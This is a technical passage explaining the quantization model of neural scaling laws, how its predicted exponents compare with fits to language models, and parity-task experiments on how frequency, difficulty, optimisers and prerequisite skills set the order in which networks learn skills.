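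The fitted constants are also unstable. On the 20 runs, SoftQ gives α = 0.14 and a loss floor of 0.31. When Xu and colleagues left out the 400-million-token runs, the fitted floor fell almost to zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict web text with near certainty. On the runs by Kim and colleagues, the same law gives α = 0.59 and a floor of 2.44. The law interpolates well, but nobody can yet use it to measure α. The experiments also cover only a 20-fold range in network size and a fourfold range in data.

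### Do larger networks learn more from each sample?

The derivations treat the threshold τ and the learning time T as fixed properties of the skills, which Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. In the model, extra parameters only add room for more skills. In practice, larger networks also learn more efficiently, and a developer can make up for scarce data with a larger network.

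It is easy to see what would change. Suppose that τ falls with network size as N^(−δ) for some positive δ. A network that has room to spare but not enough data can then learn quanta up to n ∝ (D N^δ)^(1/(α+1)), and its reducible loss falls as

(D N^δ)^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the loss would keep falling as N^(−0.14), even though data is the only constraint. If T fell in the same way, the compute exponent would rise from α/(α+2) to α/(α+2−δ), or from 0.17 to 0.21 in this example. A parameter exponent measured on real networks could therefore reflect both room for more skills and faster learning of each one.

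In the runs by Xu and colleagues on 100 million tokens, the loss still fell slightly, from 3.37 to 3.34, as the model grew from 664 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Either a smooth transition between two fixed limits or a threshold that falls as models grow would explain this.

Another of their results shows that the threshold τ cannot depend on the skill alone. They added a second training objective, in which the network also predicts the next token from a copy of the text with randomly chosen tokens hidden. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In the quantization model, this means τ fell by roughly a quarter, although the skills and the text were the same. If the training method can lower the threshold, a larger network might too, but this experiment doesn't show that.

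### Measured exponents

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, is the usual reference for language models. It reports exponents of 0.076 for parameters (α_N) and 0.095 for data (α_D). The quantization model requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, and it predicts α_D = 0.071 from α_N = 0.076.

The Pythia models deviate in the opposite direction. Michaud and colleagues evaluated the four smallest at 143 points during training and found step exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. These are smaller than the parameter exponent of 0.083, as the theory requires, but well below the predicted 0.077. One possible reason is that these small networks were running out of capacity to learn more skills by the end of training, which would flatten the curve of loss against steps.

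Neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Michaud and colleagues subtracted a loss floor in these fits. Subtracting a floor L∞ multiplies the exponent measured at loss L by L/(L − L∞). If the parameter and data exponents are measured over the same range of losses, both rise by the same factor. Subtracting a floor is therefore unlikely on its own to reverse the order of the two exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found. The quantization model could produce their order if rarer quanta took up more parameters, which would lower α_N and leave α_D unchanged.

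The Chinchilla law includes a floor on the loss and allows separate exponents for parameters and data. Xu and colleagues consider the law wrong for repeated data, but their fits of it can still serve as a rough check.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data or step exponent | Predicted from the parameter exponent | Loss floor subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 (data) | 0.071 | none |
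| Pythia models | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 (steps) | 0.077 | none |
| Chinchilla law, 20 runs by Xu and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.29 (data) | 0.34 | 2.11 |
| Chinchilla law, runs by Kim and colleagues | 1.16 | 0.46 (data) | 0.54 | 2.66 |

In both fits with a floor, the data exponent is the smaller one, and it is within about 15 per cent of the prediction. But exponents of 0.5 or 1.2 are far from the 0.08 that researchers get without a floor, and the fitted exponent depends as much on the choice of law as on the data. On the same 20 runs, the Chinchilla law gives a parameter exponent of 0.52 and SoftQ gives 0.14.

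In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues compared pairs of data and parameter exponents (α_D and α_N) from several earlier studies with their formula, α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1). In most of the pairs from one study, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent. The exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues are slightly closer to the formula than to α_D = α_N, which other theories of scaling predict. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the results are too messy to definitively support or contradict their model.

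The two formulas are also hard to tell apart at the exponents measured without a floor. For α_N = 0.083 they predict 0.077 and 0.083, a difference of 8 per cent, while the highest step exponent among the four Pythia models is about 60 per cent above the lowest. At α_N = 0.4 the formulas predict 0.29 and 0.4, which a well-controlled experiment could distinguish.

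## The test on artificial data: many parity problems with power-law frequencies

The derivation cannot be tested cleanly on language models, because nobody can set α in natural text or list the skills that text requires. Michaud and colleagues therefore built an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which they chose α and knew the quanta in advance.

### A single parity problem

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of bits and has to output the parity of a few of them, always at the same positions. It has to learn from examples which positions matter. With 100 bits and three relevant positions, there are 161,700 possible sets of positions.

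A parity problem is very close to a skill that a network either has or lacks, because using only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve its predictions. Suppose the answer depends on the bits at positions 2, 3 and 7, and a network uses only those at 2 and 3. The bit at position 7 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the answer is too. The best the network can do is give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Once it uses all three bits correctly, the loss is zero.

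*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied how networks learn parity problems. During training, the loss plateaus and then drops.

### Many problems in one dataset

The multitask version combines in one dataset many parity problems, or subtasks, each with its own relevant positions. Each input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position gives the number of the subtask. The task bits are random.

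In a small version with four control bits and eight task bits, subtask 1 might use task bits 1, 4 and 7, and subtask 2 might use task bits 2, 3 and 7. In the input 0100 10110010, the second control bit is on, so the relevant task bits are 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is 2, which is even, so the answer is 0. In the input 1000 10110010, the task bits are the same but the first control bit is on, so the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 1. Their sum is 3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. A network that has learned subtask 2 still has to learn which bits subtask 1 uses.

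The control bits also set how often each subtask appears. Michaud and colleagues switched on control bit i with probability proportional to i^(−(α+1)), as QH3 assumes. Their main experiment has 500 subtasks, 100 task bits, three relevant bits per subtask and α = 0.4. The most common subtask makes up 35 per cent of the samples, the tenth 1.4 per cent, the hundredth 0.05 per cent and the last about one sample in 17,000.

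### What the networks learned

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of units (neurons) between input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 600 input bits and applies the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The researchers used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

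To measure the effect of network size, they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons (roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters). Each run lasted 200,000 steps, with 20,000 fresh samples per step. On average, a batch contains about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and one example of the rarest. Tracking the loss during a run shows the effect of training time.

To measure the effect of data, they repeatedly trained a network with ample capacity, each time on a fixed set of between 10,000 and 5 million samples. They used early stopping, recording the lowest test loss during each run.

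The average loss fell along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes in all three cases. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. Network size and data each had a rough threshold below which a network failed at a given subtask and above which it succeeded. Solving the hundredth subtask takes the loss on that subtask from 1 bit to zero but lowers the average by only 0.0005 bits. Networks learned subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The curve for network size was noisier than the one for data, where all runs used the same random starting values. Michaud and colleagues suspect that these values influence which subtasks a small network learns.

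The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a power law in a real network trained in the ordinary way. But two of the three hypotheses are built into the data. Parity problems are all-or-nothing, each sample needs exactly one of them, and their frequencies follow a power law because Michaud and colleagues chose them that way. The experiment could have refuted only QH2, which says that networks learn the most used quanta first, and the rules that convert parameters, samples and steps into a number of learned quanta. QH2 held approximately, but the conversion rules held less well.

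### Where the exponents miss

The model assumes that the number of steps needed to learn a subtask is inversely proportional to its frequency p_k. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its test loss fell below 0.1 bits and found that the learning time grows only as p_k^(−0.81). The hundredth subtask is about 630 times rarer than the first, so under the model's assumption it should take about 630 times as long to learn, but with the measured exponent it takes about 185 times as long.

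Using Adam may be one reason. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so parameters that matter only for rare subtasks get relatively larger steps than they would in plain gradient descent. Nobody has tested this explanation on the task.

The loss falls faster when the network learns rare subtasks earlier than the theory predicts. For α = 0.4 the theory predicts a step exponent α_S of 0.29, and Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They attribute the difference to the learning times, but the learning times explain less than half of it. If the k-th subtask takes a time proportional to k^(0.81 × 1.4), or about k^1.13, the number of subtasks learned after S steps grows as S^(1/1.13), and the loss falls with an exponent of 0.4/1.13, or about 0.35.

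The rest may arise because the derivation assumes an infinite list of subtasks, while the list here has 500. After the network has learned the first n subtasks, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−α) − 500^(−α), which falls faster than n^(−α) and reaches zero at n = 500. The table gives the step exponent for different stretches of the curve, assuming the network learns the subtasks strictly in order.

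| Subtasks learned over the stretch | Endless list, time ∝ 1/p_k | Endless list, time ∝ p_k^(−0.81) | 500 subtasks, time ∝ 1/p_k | 500 subtasks, time ∝ p_k^(−0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

With both corrections, the exponent from the first subtask to the hundredth is 0.44, close to the measured 0.45. Other stretches of the curve give values anywhere from 0.35 to 0.54, so the agreement shouldn't be given much weight. But the corrections are large enough to close the gap, so the measured exponent gives no reason to doubt that the loss is a sum over separate subtasks. However, 500 subtasks are too few for a precise test of the formula.

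Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α. The step exponent was always higher than predicted. The data exponent α_D was substantially too high when α was small, which they attribute to early stopping. When a network trains repeatedly on the same samples, it can memorise the answers for rare subtasks without finding the rule. It then gives confident answers to new inputs it can't solve. A network that assigns 99 per cent to one answer and is right half the time has a loss of 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit if it assigns 50 per cent to each answer. The average test loss can therefore start rising while the network is still learning other subtasks, and early stopping then ends training before it has learned them.

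In support of this, Michaud and colleagues counted all the subtasks that a network eventually learned, including those it learned after the stopping point. That number grew approximately in proportion to D^(1/(α+1)), consistent with the threshold argument.

Using only 500 subtasks would also produce this pattern. At α = 0.1, the loss between the 10th and the 100th subtask then falls with an exponent of about 0.43 in the number of subtasks learned and 0.39 in the number of samples. With infinitely many subtasks, the exponents would be 0.10 and 0.09. At α = 1, the correction for the finite number of subtasks is only about 7 per cent. So even if the number of learned subtasks follows the theory exactly, α_D comes out far too high for small α and about right for large α. Early stopping may also matter, but it isn't needed to explain the direction of the error.

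The parameter exponent is harder to explain. The theory predicts that α_N equals α, and the short list should raise the measured value, most of all when α is small. Michaud and colleagues found α_N above α when α was large and below it when α was small. Something must flatten the curve at small α by more than the short list steepens it. They suggest that a network's size affects how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. Learning out of order would also flatten the curve, since a small network that uses its capacity on rare subtasks reduces its loss only a little.

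### A version with an exact solution

Nam and colleagues replaced the neural network with a model simple enough to solve by hand. As in the parameter law described earlier, the skills are given in advance. For each subtask k, the skill function g_k equals +1 or −1 according to the parity of the relevant bits when control bit k is on, and 0 otherwise. Only one control bit is on at a time, so no two of these functions are nonzero on the same input. They are therefore orthogonal, and what the model does on one subtask has no effect on the others.

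The correct output is the sum of all the g_k (up to a scale factor, set to 1 here), and the model's output is

a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + …

Training adjusts the numbers a_k and b_k, whose product R_k = a_k b_k is the strength of skill k. The model ignores subtask k at R_k = 0 and solves it at R_k = 1. With squared error, the loss on subtask k is (1 − R_k)²/2, and the average loss is the sum of these losses weighted by the frequencies p_k.

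The reason for using two numbers per skill is to imitate a network with two layers, where a signal has to pass through both. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, and with unlimited data,

da_k/dt = η p_k b_k (1 − R_k), db_k/dt = η p_k a_k (1 − R_k).

Each number grows at a speed proportional to the other. If both start out small and equal, it follows that

dR_k/dt = 2 η p_k R_k (1 − R_k).

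This is the equation for logistic growth, which also describes a population that multiplies until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow at first because R_k is small, and slow at the end because 1 − R_k is small. If r is the strength at the start, the solution is the S-shaped (sigmoid) curve

R_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−2 η p_k t)).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had found the same kind of curve in linear two-layer networks in 2014.

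Skill k reaches half strength at time

t_k = ln(1/r − 1) / (2 η p_k).

The time to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p_k, and so to k^(α+1). The learning-time rule that Michaud and colleagues had only assumed therefore follows from the model, and T, the time for the most common quantum in their formula, is ζ(α+1) ln(1/r − 1)/(2η).

How abrupt a skill looks depends on the starting strength. If r is one billionth, a skill takes about 8.9/(η p_k) to reach 5 per cent and another 2.9/(η p_k) to reach 95 per cent, so the plateau is about three times as long as the rise. At α = 0.4, each of the first four skills then finishes its rise before the next begins. Later rises overlap because neighbouring skills have almost the same frequency. When the hundredth skill reaches 5 per cent, about 18 more common ones are still below 95 per cent.

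The loss still follows a power law even though the periods in which different skills are learned overlap. A skill's progress depends only on the product p_k t. If training runs 2^(α+1) times as long, skill 200 is as far along as skill 100 was before, and likewise for every pair k and 2k. The pattern of learned, half-learned and unlearned skills stretches by a factor of two along the list, and the loss falls by a factor of 2^α. The loss is therefore proportional to t^(−α/(α+1)), as in the quantization model.

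This argument doesn't depend on the S shape. Nam and colleagues also considered a model with a single number per skill, in which R_k = 1 − e^(−η p_k t). Every skill in this model starts to improve at the first step, with no plateau, but the model obeys the same scaling laws. So a power law in the average loss requires separate skills with power-law frequencies, each learned at a speed proportional to its frequency, but it doesn't require skills to be learned suddenly. The abruptness comes from the layered structure and needs separate evidence.

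### The laws with their constants

With n skills from an endless list, and with unlimited data and time, the loss in the model of Nam and colleagues is approximately

n^(−α) / (2α ζ(α+1)).

This is the formula from the three hypotheses with a gain of 1/2 per skill. If the list is finite, the loss is multiplied by 1 − γ^α, where γ is the share of all skills that the model contains. With 100 skills out of 500 and α = 0.4, this factor is 0.47. The short list in Michaud and colleagues' experiment thus removes about half of the expected loss at that point, which is why their curves bend so much.

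When time is the limit, the loss is approximately A (ηt)^(−α/(α+1)), with

A = [ζ(α+1)^(−1/(α+1)) / (α+1)] ∫_0^∞ u^(−1/(α+1)) Φ(u) du,

Φ(u) = ½ (1 + e^(2u) / (1/r − 1))^(−2).

Here u is η p_k t, and Φ(u) is the loss on a skill that has reached that stage. The starting strength r has a weak effect on the constant and none on the exponent. At α = 0.4, lowering r from a thousandth to a billionth makes the plateaus about four and a half times as long but raises the loss at a given time by only about 40 per cent.

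When data is the limiting factor, the simple model behaves like Hutter's learner, because the functions g_k are built in and a single example is enough to learn a skill fully. This gives the exponent α/(α+1) for data as well. The best way to divide a compute budget between skills and training time also follows the rule derived earlier for the quantization model.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions. To treat data as unlimited, they assume that the number of samples is much larger than the cube of the training time (measured in suitable units). These assumptions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and the simulations follow the predicted lines.

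### Predicting real networks

A real network doesn't start with ready-made parity functions, so Nam and colleagues added one constant for each resource and fitted these constants to a two-layer network trained on a single skill. They then used the constants to predict how a network would learn five skills with α = 0.6, 32 task bits and three relevant bits per skill. This is a real prediction because the fit does not use the later skills.

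The network learned 22 times more slowly than the model with ready-made skills. It needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it, which directly measures the threshold τ for this task and network. At α = 0.6, a dataset needs about 1,350 samples to include 800 examples of the most common of the five skills, and about 17,700 to include 800 of the rarest. Each skill took up about four hidden neurons.

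With these constants the model predicted roughly when each of the five skills would appear as training time, data or network size grew. The deviations are different for each resource. As training time grows, real networks begin to learn a skill when the model predicts but take longer to finish, because several neurons learn the same skill, each following its own S-curve at its own speed. As data grows, real networks learn a skill more abruptly than the model predicts. In the fitted model, a skill with 400 of the required 800 examples reaches a strength of 1 − √(1/2), or 29 per cent, whereas a real network with few examples of a skill learns almost nothing. Nam and colleagues speculate that the network treats the few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common skills.

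The results are least regular when network size is varied. A network with ten hidden neurons has room for two complete skills and half of a third. In nine of ten runs at this size, the third skill reached a strength of between 0.52 and 0.92, better than the predicted 0.5, but one of these nine runs failed at the second skill. In the remaining run, the network learned the fourth skill and left out the third. A model in which networks always use their capacity for the most frequent skills cannot produce the two runs that skipped a skill.

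Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The time a skill took to reach 5 per cent strength grew as k^(α+1), or in proportion to 1/p_k, whereas Michaud and colleagues had found p_k^(−0.81). The two results are hard to compare because Nam and colleagues measured when a skill starts to appear, over a 21-fold range of frequencies, while Michaud and colleagues measured when a subtask was nearly solved, over a 6,000-fold range.

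### A proof for gradient descent

Both the solvable model and the parity task separate the skills by giving each one its own function or its own control bit. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a network that has to find the skills itself, when every input uses all of them. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random samples, here one new sample per step.

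In the setting of Ren and colleagues, the input is a list of d random numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Each skill p has its own direction in that space, and its response depends on how far the point lies along that direction. The correct output is the sum of all the responses, each multiplied by a strength a_p. A two-layer network is trained only on inputs and outputs, and its neurons must rotate to align with the skills' directions. Ren and colleagues chose a response that has no linear or quadratic correlation with the input, so a neuron pointing in a random direction gets almost no signal, much as in a parity problem.

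The quantity to follow is the squared overlap v between a neuron and its target direction, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they agree. In the simplest case, as long as v is small, it obeys

dv/dt ≈ 8 a v², so v(t) ≈ 1 / (1/v_0 − 8 a t),

where v_0 is the overlap at the start, typically around 1/d. The formula explodes at the critical time 1/(8 a v_0). With v_0 = 0.0005, the overlap has only doubled to 0.001 halfway to that time. It reaches 0.005 after 90 per cent of the time and 0.05 after 99 per cent. The neuron turns almost all the way in a short interval around the critical time. This is a sharper transition than logistic growth gives.

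Once a neuron has matched a skill, that skill no longer contributes to the error, so training stops pushing other neurons toward it and they learn different skills. Ren and colleagues prove that under these conditions the skills barely interfere with each other, and that the total loss is close to a staircase that drops by a_p² for each skill.

If the strengths follow a power law, a_p ∝ p^(−β) with β greater than 1/2, the many steps add up to a smooth power law. The share of the loss due to skill p is proportional to p^(−2β), so 2β corresponds to α + 1 in the quantization model. After n skills are learned, the loss is proportional to n^(−(2β−1)), which equals n^(−α), as in that model.

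The exponent for training steps depends on how the learning rate is set as well as on the list of skills. A skill's share of the loss is the square of its strength, but the signal that turns the neuron is proportional to the strength itself. With a fixed learning rate, the time needed to learn a skill is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of its share of the loss. The loss then falls as t^(−2α/(α+1)), with twice the exponent that Michaud and colleagues predict. But weaker skills also need a smaller learning rate, because otherwise the randomness of individual samples hides their signal. If the number of samples is known in advance and the learning rate is the largest that still works for the weakest learnable skill, the exponent becomes α/(α+1), as in the quantization model.

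Ren and colleagues checked the predictions in a simulation with 1,024 skills, 2,048 input dimensions and β = 0.8, which corresponds to α = 0.6. They ran gradient descent on the exact average loss, without sampling noise. They predicted that the loss would fall as compute grew, with an exponent of 1/3, if the network size was the best one for each compute budget. The simulated slope was slightly steeper, which they attributed to the cut-off in the list of skills, the same effect that bends the curves for 500 parity problems.

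The simulation matters because the theorem covers only extreme cases. Up to constant factors, the proof requires more than 10^32 input dimensions even for ten skills, ten neurons and a one-in-ten chance of failure. Real networks are far smaller, so the evidence that the mechanism also works at ordinary sizes comes from experiments.

The proof also shows that the order of learning depends partly on chance. All the skills are present in every input, so frequency cannot set the order. In the simplest case, the network first learns the skill with the largest product of its strength and its best initial overlap with any neuron, then the one with the next largest product among the remaining skills and neurons, and so on. A weaker skill can be learned before a slightly stronger one if some neuron happens to start out pointing closer to it. Nam and colleagues suspected this kind of luck in their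 small networks.

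## What decides the order: frequency, difficulty and prerequisites

The basic quantization model orders skills only by how often they are used. This rule fits multitask parity well because the subtasks are equally hard and none depends on another. Skills in natural text presumably differ in difficulty, and many build on others. If frequency still decided the order, we could predict when a model will learn a skill by counting how often the skill is used.

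### Why gradient descent favours frequent skills

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat derive a rule for the order in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. A training step moves the parameters against the average gradient g, scaled by the learning rate η. Suppose a network lacks quantum q, and call the direction in parameter space that would build it v. Examples that use q push the network along v with an average strength s_q. The derivation assumes that all other examples contribute no systematic push in that direction. Since only a share p_q of the examples use q, a step moves the network a distance of about η p_q s_q along v. If it has to travel a distance d_q before the skill works, the number of steps is

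T_q ≈ d_q / (η p_q s_q) = κ_q / (η p_q), where κ_q = d_q / s_q.

Minniti and colleagues call κ_q the conditional complexity of the quantum. The complexity is conditional because both the distance and the push depend on what the network has already learned. The network next learns the quantum with the highest priority, p_q/κ_q, among those within reach. If κ is the same for all quanta, the learning time is proportional to 1/p_q, as the basic model assumes.

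The assumption that other examples don't interfere is a strong one, since all skills share the same parameters. Nam and colleagues suggest that it might hold approximately because parameters useful for frequent skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones. Learning therefore separates into stages, and skills in different stages hardly affect each other.

To test frequency on its own, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks of two bits each, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and the step at which the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks exactly in order from most to least frequent and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. Two runs with new starting values gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two that reassigned the frequencies among the tasks gave −0.71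 and −0.63. So frequency is the main influence on the order, but far from the only one, even among tasks that look equally hard.

### Optimisers and waiting times

The derivation is for plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train with Adam or similar methods, which rescale each parameter's step. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, and it began to improve rapidly only when the network had learned the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

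They reproduced it in a simple model where each skill is a direction in parameter space, and the skill level is the distance the parameters have moved in that direction. With plain gradient descent, the rarer skill's delay grew roughly as 1/p. With SignGD, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and so moves every parameter by the same amount, the rarer skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. With Adam, the delay was in between.

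Suppose the common skill pushes a parameter up by 0.9 and the rare skill pushes it down by 0.1. The sum is 0.8, so SignGD moves the parameter up, and the rare skill has no influence. Once the network has learned the common skill, only the push of −0.1 remains, and SignGD moves the parameter down by a full step. The network therefore learns the rare skill after the common one, but at full speed.

Learning skills one after another depends on the skills sharing parameters. When Liu and colleagues gave each of four skills its own parameter, with importances from 1 down to 0.001, SignGD learned all four at the same pace. When they spread each skill over all four parameters, it learned them one after another.

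They summarise the competition in an equation. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0).

η is an effective learning rate. N_0 is movement that doesn't contribute to any skill, and it increases with noise and with smaller batches. Because of the sum in the denominator, the skills share a fixed amount of movement, so more movement for one skill leaves less for the others.

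If N_0 is zero, adding up the equations shows that the total amount of skill grows at a constant rate, whatever the frequencies. With two skills used on 99 and 1 per cent of samples, the rare one then takes 2.1 times as long as the common one to be 90 per cent learned, compared with 99 times as long under the 1/p rule. With N_0 = 0.1, it takes 22 times as long. If N_0 is much larger than the sum, the equation becomes du_i/dt ≈ −(η/N_0) p_i u_i, which gives the 1/p rule. In all these cases the network learns the more frequent skill first, so the choice of optimiser changes the timing but not the order.

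If learning n skills takes time proportional to n, the loss falls with training steps S as S^(−α) instead of S^(−α/(α+1)). The two formulas are nearly the same at the Pythia exponent, so the loss curve there would hardly show which timing rule holds.

Liu and colleagues point to published fits of the Chinchilla data as a possible test between the basic model and the Domino model. The original fit has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a later replication found 0.34 and 0.37. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the basic model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is closer to the original fit, and the Domino model predicts 0.34, which is closer to the replication.

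They also trained networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam's averaging constants. Both exponents changed with the settings, so they depend on the training method as well as on the list of skills. For the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to fall between α/(α+1) and α. This doesn't show which rule is more accurate, because there were again only 500 subtasks, and a short list by itself raises the measured exponents.

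The order can change if a network is too small to learn everything. When the simple model has 40 skills but only ten parameters, the skills' directions overlap, and progress on one can undo progress on another. Liu and colleagues found that in this case Lion, another recent optimiser, learned some skills completely and others not at all, and some skills it missed were more frequent than some it learned.

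### When difficulty outweighs frequency

Under the priority formula, a network can learn a rare skill before a common one. If one skill is used on 1 per cent of samples with κ = 10, and another on 0.2 per cent with κ = 1, their priorities are 0.001 and 0.002, so the network learns the rarer skill first.

A network can learn an easy skill long before a harder one that it needs at least as often. An experiment that Minniti and colleagues designed for another purpose gives a clear example. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined a single bit that only that task used with a parity of three bits that eight tasks shared. The network therefore needed the shared parity at least as often as any of the single bits that went with it. In the task that they followed closely, the network had learned the single bit by step 750 but took more than 11,000 steps, about 15 times as long, to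 learn the parity. A single bit correlates with the answer from the start, while using one or two bits of a three-bit parity doesn't help at all.

The loss on this task also fell in two steps. The answer was the NAND of the two ingredients, which is 0 when both ingredients are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned neither ingredient has a loss of at least 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three times out of four. Learning one ingredient lowers the minimum loss to 0.5 bits, and learning both lowers it to zero. The measured loss stayed near 0.5 bits until the network learned the shared parity.

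*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) gives difficulty an even larger role. It describes training as a series of jumps between internal algorithms, and borrows from physics the rule that the waiting time for a jump grows exponentially with the height of the barrier it must cross. Under this rule, modest differences in difficulty would outweigh large differences in frequency. But the paper assumes the rule by analogy and does not derive it from gradient descent.

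There is no agreed way to measure a skill's difficulty, κ. For parities, researchers can count the relevant bits. For a skill in natural text, they could infer κ from how long the network took to learn it, but then the formula p/κ would fit any order of learning. The formula can be tested only with a measure of difficulty fixed in advance.

### Skills built from other skills

How hard a skill is to learn may depend largely on what the network already knows. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this with a variant of the multitask parity problem in which several control bits can be on at once, instead of exactly one. The answer is the parity of all the bits that belong to the subtasks whose control bits are on. The experiment used four subtasks of four bits each, and a composite task with all four control bits on, which requires the parity of 16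 bits out of 64.

Finding those 16 bits directly is practically hopeless, because there are about 5 × 10^14 possible sets. Finding four bits is feasible, because there are only 635,376 sets. Once a network can compute the four smaller parities, it only has to take the parity of those four results.

Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples, even though they could see five times as many composite samples because every sample was composite.

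Simply counting how often a skill is used gives the wrong prediction here. In the composite-only data, every sample requires all four of the smaller parities, so each has a frequency of 1, yet the networks did not learn them. Knowing one smaller parity does not lower the loss on a composite sample, because the other 12 bits still leave the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1. The frequency that matters is how often a skill lowers the loss given the skills the network already has. To learn skills that must be combined, a network also needs samples where each skill is useful alone.

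Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task faster than networks with one, presumably because they can compute the smaller parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. Widening the single hidden layer to match the deeper networks' parameter count did not close the gap, as 16 of 40 networks succeeded, compared with 19 of 40 at the original width. The one-layer networks still did better with the mixture than with composite samples alone, so part of the benefit of easier examples does not come from building one skill on another. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show effects of this strength.

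In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues trained a network to take 32 bits and output three parities: one of bits 1 and 2, one of bits 3 and 4, and one of bits 1 to 4. All three were equally frequent. The network began to learn the third just after it had mastered the first two. To test whether the third came later only because a parity of four bits is harder than a parity of two, they replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally long but can't be built from the other two. The network learned this parity much later, so it must have used the first two parities in some way to learn the original third.

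One way to model prerequisites is to multiply a skill's learning speed by a factor that stays near zero until its prerequisites are learned. In one simulated chain of three skills, the least frequent skill was learned first and the most frequent last, because each later skill required the one before it. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies a stricter rule. It arranges skills in levels, and a model learns a skill only after learning all of its prerequisites on the level below.

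### Whether a prerequisite is really required

In practice, a network may learn a skill without first learning its prerequisite. Minniti and colleagues tested this by arranging two-bit parities in a tree. The answer at the top position is the parity of that position's two bits. The answer at any lower position, a "child", is the NAND of its parent's answer and its own parity. The network receives only the bits and a label for the position it must answer, so it can learn the child's answer directly.

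Whether the network learned a parent task or its child first depended on how often each appeared in the data. When children were 1.1 times as frequent as parents, the network learned the parent first in all 96 cases checked across three runs. The child came first in 7 cases when children were twice as frequent, and in 73 when they were five times as frequent. At five times the frequency, treating each task as a separate skill also predicted the loss curve better than assuming that every child requires its parent, with a typical error of 0.07 bits instead of 0.14.

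This differs from the composite parity, which no network learned without its parts. The likely reason is that each half of a NAND lowers the loss by itself, so a network can learn the parent's parity from the child's examples. In a parity of parities, each part lowers the loss only once the network has learned all the others. Whether one skill is a prerequisite for another thus depends on how they combine and on the mixture of training data.

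Minniti and colleagues used a deeper tree of 60 positions to compare the effects of frequency and depth. Learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), very close to the 1/p rule, and frequency alone explained 91 per cent of the variance. Each additional level of depth multiplied learning time by 1.14, and including depth raised the explained variance to 93 per cent. Five extra levels multiply learning time by 1.9, which is less than the effect of halving the frequency. They describe depth as slowing learning rather than imposing a strict prerequisite.

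### Costs that rise along the list

If rarer skills are systematically harder, the exponents change. Minniti and colleagues let the number of parameters that the k-th quantum takes up grow as k^(δ_P). The first n quanta then take up a number of parameters proportional to n^(1+δ_P), and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α/(1+δ_P)). Similarly, they let the number of examples needed to learn the k-th quantum, the threshold τ, grow as k^(δ_D). The last quantum the network can learn is the one for which D n^(−(α+1)) ∝ n^(δ_D). This gives

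α_N = α/(1 + δ_P) and α_D = α/(1 + α + δ_D).

When δ_P and δ_D are both zero, the exponents are those of the basic model. At α = 0.4, raising δ_P from 0 to 0.5 lowers the parameter exponent from 0.40 to 0.27, and raising δ_D from 0 to 0.5 lowers the data exponent from 0.29 to 0.21.

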